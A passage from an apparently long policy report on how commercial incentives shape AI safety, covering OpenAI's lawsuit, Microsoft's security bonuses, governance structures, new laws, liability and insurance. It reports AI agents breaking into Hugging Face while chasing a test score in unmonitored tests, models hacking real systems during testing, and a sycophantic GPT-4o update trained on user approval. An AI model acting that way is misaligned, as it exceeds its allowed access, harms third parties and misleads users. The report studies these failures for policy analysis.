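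Robinson's criticism applies less easily to the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. His broader point still fits, since OpenAI strengthened its monitoring only after the agents had caused harm. On the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi draws a useful distinction between using a failure to find the underlying problem and repeatedly patching its latest symptom. OpenAI's changes to training are an attempt at the former, but it will take time to see whether they prevent new kinds of misbehaviour.

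Robinson had an unusually good view of OpenAI's launches, but his essay is one person's judgement, and he mainly blames overconfidence and haste. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to push for change but found this almost impossible at the speed the company was moving. Investors' demands might explain that speed, but so might ambition or a sincere belief that OpenAI should build the technology first.

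### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. He blames a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

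The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incidents weren't all attacks on other companies, and some may have been minor. But if the numbers are right, anyone who judged OpenAI's safety by its public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

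OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures make it less likely that the cause was unique to OpenAI's culture, but commercial pressure could still have contributed, since all three companies compete.

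California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company with quarterly revenue of about $10 billion. The court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure. If the penalty stayed that small, court-ordered changes or the loss of profits would probably give OpenAI a stronger reason to invest in safety than the penalty would.

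### How strongly each case implicates incentives

Several pieces of evidence link OpenAI's metrics to its decision to release the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has said that it trained the model partly on users' approval and released it because users liked it. Employees have described how much the company valued return visits. There is weaker evidence that OpenAI's need for revenue caused the decision. A nonprofit that wanted to please its users might have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same A/B test.

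The agents at Hugging Face were also pursuing a score, but one that OpenAI had set for the models, not for its managers. Linking the break-in to commercial pressure would require showing why the company left those tests unmonitored. Two plausible reasons are cost, since monitoring uses a lot of computing power, and a need for quick results. OpenAI says it thought other work was riskier, and a company without competitors could have made the same misjudgment.

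Internal records could help decide between these explanations. If engineers had asked to monitor the tests and managers had refused because of cost or schedule, the case for commercial pressure would be much stronger. If nobody had thought the tests needed monitoring, poor judgement would be the more likely cause. California's lawsuit may reveal such records, since each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other before trial.

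## Attempts to change what developers are rewarded for

The remedy with the best evidence was tested outside AI, in Gujarat, where changing who chose and paid pollution auditors reduced both false reports and pollution. Nobody has run a similar trial on AI developers. Microsoft tied pay to security in 2024 and has since published figures on its security work, so outsiders can partly check that attempt. The case for new laws, compulsory insurance and limits on the speed of development still rests mostly on argument, because these measures are either very recent or not yet in force.

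### Microsoft's security bonus

In 2023, hackers broke into a Microsoft email service and read the emails of senior US officials. A government panel concluded in April 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on security milestones and to put security ahead of new features, according to The Star's *Microsoft ties pay for top bosses to meeting cybersecurity goals* (2024). ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that a third of the individual-performance part of executives' bonuses would depend on a security review by the board's pay committee, advised by an outside party.

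In the multitask model, rewarding a neglected task can draw effort back to it, but only if the reward is large enough to compete with the rewards for other tasks. Pay details that Microsoft gave its shareholders in 2025 suggest that its reward for security was too small. Security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus, which had a target of $7.5 million, while revenue and operating income determined 70%. Nadella also received a share award with a target value of $50 million, which depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies.

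A rise in Nadella's security score from the lowest possible to the highest would have added $1.5 million to his bonus. A rise in Microsoft's share performance from the bottom of its scale to the top would have added 25 times as much, $37.5 million, to his share award, assuming that revenue growth was on target and ignoring changes in the share price.

Microsoft's board gave its chief executive, Satya Nadella, 140 out of 200 for security for the year ending June 2025, mostly for effort and progress, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. Judging effort is reasonable when serious breaches are rare, but it also lets a company raise the score by spending more visibly. An annual bonus can also miss failures, because a flaw introduced in one year may be exploited in another. In July 2025, just after the bonus year ended, hackers attacked organisations through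 flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that its first patch hadn't fully fixed.

The board's discretion had a larger effect than the formula could. In 2024, before the security category existed, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the attacks, and the board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. Quartz reported that he had otherwise been eligible for a payout of more than 138% on some measures. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because of share awards. In 2026 his total pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) links the smaller cash bonus to weak Xbox revenue.

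Microsoft also made security part of how it judges its other employees. In a 2024 memo, the company told staff that failing to be proactive about security could affect their promotions and pay rises, and warned them not to treat security as a "check-the-box compliance exercise" (Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo*). Every employee's review now includes a "Security Core Priority", according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Employees could satisfy this requirement by describing routine work as security work, so its effect depends heavily on whether managers can tell the difference.

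Security also competes with newer priorities. UC Today's *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage* quotes an executive telling managers to consider AI use when they assess staff, although Microsoft said it had no formal review of such use. A company can drop a criterion too. Sharma (2025), in *Tech Giant Microsoft Ends Mandatory D&I Scoring for Employees*, reports that Microsoft removed diversity, previously another core priority, from its reviews.

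Microsoft's progress figures are more informative than a count of completed training courses because they track changes that close routes attackers could use. The company's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of combinations of users and devices, and that Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, such as servers and storage. But these figures are process measures, and the company didn't report whether successful attacks had become rarer.

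According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of its security objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The previous report covered 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If the total hasn't changed, the summary leaves out the other ten.

Microsoft clearly did a great deal of security work after 2024, but changing its bonuses may have had little to do with it. The company was also responding to government criticism and worried customers. No similar company did everything else but left its bonuses unchanged, so the effect of the bonuses can't be separated out by comparison.

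No frontier developer appears to have announced a comparable bonus for AI safety. *AI in Incentive Plans*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how public companies factor AI into executives' pay. In the 28% that do so through individual assessments, boards mainly consider whether executives promote AI and get people to use it, though one company also rewards setting guidelines for its use. A developer could base a safety bonus partly on the planted faults its testers find, as long as the people who plant them don't share the bonus.

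### Who can stop a launch

Some developers have instead tried to change who controls the company. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm must consider the public as well as their shareholders. This legal status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but doesn't require any particular launch decision or safety budget. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, so people harmed by a model can't sue on those grounds. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had done so in 2024.

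Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It can't directly stop a launch or set a budget, but the directors it chooses can overrule or replace the chief executive. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the members' consent, so investors who disliked its decisions could have united to limit those powers.

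Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the commercial company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require stronger safeguards and halt a release. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' profits on safety matters.

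| Body | Power over a launch | Power over a safety budget | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Indirect, through directors | Indirect, through directors | Has appointed directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Indirect, through directors | Indirect, through directors | Appoints the company's board |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | Can require safeguards that cost money | No announced case of halting a release that managers wanted |

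A committee with a veto may influence decisions without using it, since managers might not propose a launch they expect it to reject. Outsiders can't tell such a committee from one that approves everything. The foundation has a financial reason to favour growth, because its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have been supervising themselves.

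The clearest test of such powers came in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board had the power to dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff and investors. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. The dispute wasn't over a particular launch, and many staff may have thought the board was wrong. But they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale.

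A developer's formal purpose can change too. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The deletion is weak evidence about what the company does, especially since the restructuring also gave its safety committee explicit powers. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, makes a more specific promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description.

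### Laws that require a process

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

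The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Felstead observes that such duties raise minimum safety practices across companies in a coordinated way, which is difficult for a single company to do. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

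Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also agree to give the people who manage severe risks adequate resources. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for staff to assess risks honestly. Those incentives could include a tester's bonus or promotion, but it would be much easier for a regulator to check that a company has an incentives policy than to find out what its managers actually reward.

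Duties like these can become a formality because a company knows far more about its models than the regulator does. SB 53 also lets each company write most of its own framework, then penalises it for breaking its promises. A company that promises six weeks of testing breaks the law if it launches after four, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing probably doesn't. The law can therefore make companies more likely to keep their promises while encouraging them to promise less.

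SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the same rate of revenue, a 3% fine for OpenAI would be about $1.2 billion, which could fund a lot of testing.

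The new laws and public criticism may each have contributed to xAI's decision to start publishing some test results. There is no evidence yet that either law has reduced harm, and an increase in published reports wouldn't show that it had.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability depends on the harm a company causes, so a regulator doesn't need to know in advance which precautions work. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new $40 million safeguard would prevent an expected $100 million of harm. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would have an expected net gain of $60 million from adding the safeguard, while a company that complies with a list of required tests would gain nothing.

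In many cases a company pays for harm only if it was negligent, meaning that it took less than reasonable care. Courts would struggle to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and might accept whatever most developers do. Under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports growing support for strict liability, but warns that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. A company that lets anyone download a model can't monitor what people do with it, so it couldn't control the risk it was taking on. Kahn adds that AI companies might start competing with their own customers, perhaps because they would rather run a risky service themselves than pay for someone else's mistakes.

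Which company in a supply chain pays for accidents may matter less than it seems. Tsoy finds that making the model's provider liable gives similar results to having only the firms that use the model bear the costs, because the provider and the firms negotiate over fees. But this applies only to frequent, small accidents.

Companies can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm. They can put risky products in a subsidiary with few assets, settle cases secretly or keep fewer records that a court could use against them. Victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Limited liability also gives a company little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

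Earnings pressure is less strongly linked to injuries in states with higher insurance costs, which is indirect evidence that charging companies for harm works. But insurers could identify dangerous employers by their frequent injuries, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

### When insurance could work

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong, but it can also make the company careless because someone else covers the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can leave part of the loss with the company, charge more for riskier behaviour, demand precautions or refuse to pay when a company breaks the terms. Some have also paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged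 companies to comply only superficially and hide information.

Compulsory insurance could change the decision of the $10 billion company in the earlier example. A $300 million safeguard would halve the company's 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, but its shareholders would gain only $50 million. If the company had to insure the full $100 billion at a price that matched the risk, the safeguard would cut its premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so it would buy the safeguard. If it had to insure only $20 billion, the safeguard would save $100 million on the premium and $50 million for shareholders, which is still less than the $300 million price. The company would have to insure at least $50 billion for the requirement to change its decision. For comparison, the shared scheme for American nuclear power stations covers about $16 billion per accident.

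The insurer must also be able to tell whether the company has installed the safeguard. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless companies the same premium.

Trout concludes that insurance is most promising for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, since market pressure is weakest there and people are most likely to misjudge the risk. Trout also finds that frontier AI companies may take too little care without insurance because they compete for market share, their safety discoveries help rivals who didn't pay for them, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Young companies with optimistic founders may also underestimate the danger.

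Ordinary insurance wouldn't solve this, because policies typically exclude catastrophes. Trout therefore proposes a law that requires a few leading developers to insure against them, preferably through a single mutual insurer that the developers would own together. Each member would then have a reason to monitor the others, since it would share their losses. A single insurer also couldn't lose business to a competitor with lower standards. Trout would ban a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because it would be insuring itself. A broad requirement to insure against routine harms would be less useful, since customers and courts already discourage many of them.

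Nobody has tried this with frontier AI. The main objection is that insurers can't estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Trout responds partly by noting that insurers have had to price cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Those cases show that insurers can set a price under great uncertainty, but a price far from the true risk gives developers the wrong incentive. The members of a mutual could also agree on standards that are easy for them to meet. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

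### Slowing everyone down

In the race models, no company can credibly promise restraint alone, but rules that slow every company could provide it. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many staff wanted such tools, but not that the tools exist.

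In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the advance of frontier AI and said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same and postponed his company's share listing until 2027, citing safety. The delay temporarily spares OpenAI the pressure of quarterly earnings forecasts, but a company making large losses may have other reasons to wait.

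OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding safety talks with Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need an exemption from competition law. But the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down. Felstead treats limits on output as one of the main legal concerns about cooperation between developers, so an agreed pause is legally riskier than sharing test methods. Two senators proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. As described, it doesn't cover an agreement to pause.

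Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A fixed wait would slow companies most when progress was fastest. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 75-day wait extends the cycle by about 42%. If AI shortens the work to 60 days, the same wait more than doubles the cycle. The wait would slow companies less if they could do other useful work during it, and it would improve safety only if they used the time to test the model and fix any problems they found.

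A company could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps. If the rule applied to improvements of 20% or more on some measure, three steps of 15% would produce a 52% improvement without triggering it. Regulators could instead count the total improvement since the last wait, but they would still need a measure that companies couldn't keep artificially low. The wait also covers internal use, so evaluators would need to see internal systems as well as released products.

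Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major bills that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, so the weaknesses in the table are this report's own predictions.

| Bill | What distinguishes it | A likely weakness |
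|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Companies could argue over what a bad result means |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months, so companies could hurry before then |

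### Whether the rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is that established companies will help write rules that keep competitors out. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.05% of a company's $40 billion revenue but 40% of a smaller company's $50 million. Required approvals also favour large companies with experienced lobbyists, and making every company wait could preserve the leader's position.

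Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its strictest requirements. A waiting period that starts when a company reaches a new capability level also affects the leader first, which gives others time to catch up. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be good for the public, so the company's motives don't show whether the rule is a good one.

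In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, reducing the number of competitors can itself make development safer. A government that accepted this argument would have to weigh the lower risk against higher prices and more power for the remaining companies. It would also need a way to restrain those companies, because a protected company might use its extra profits to move faster.
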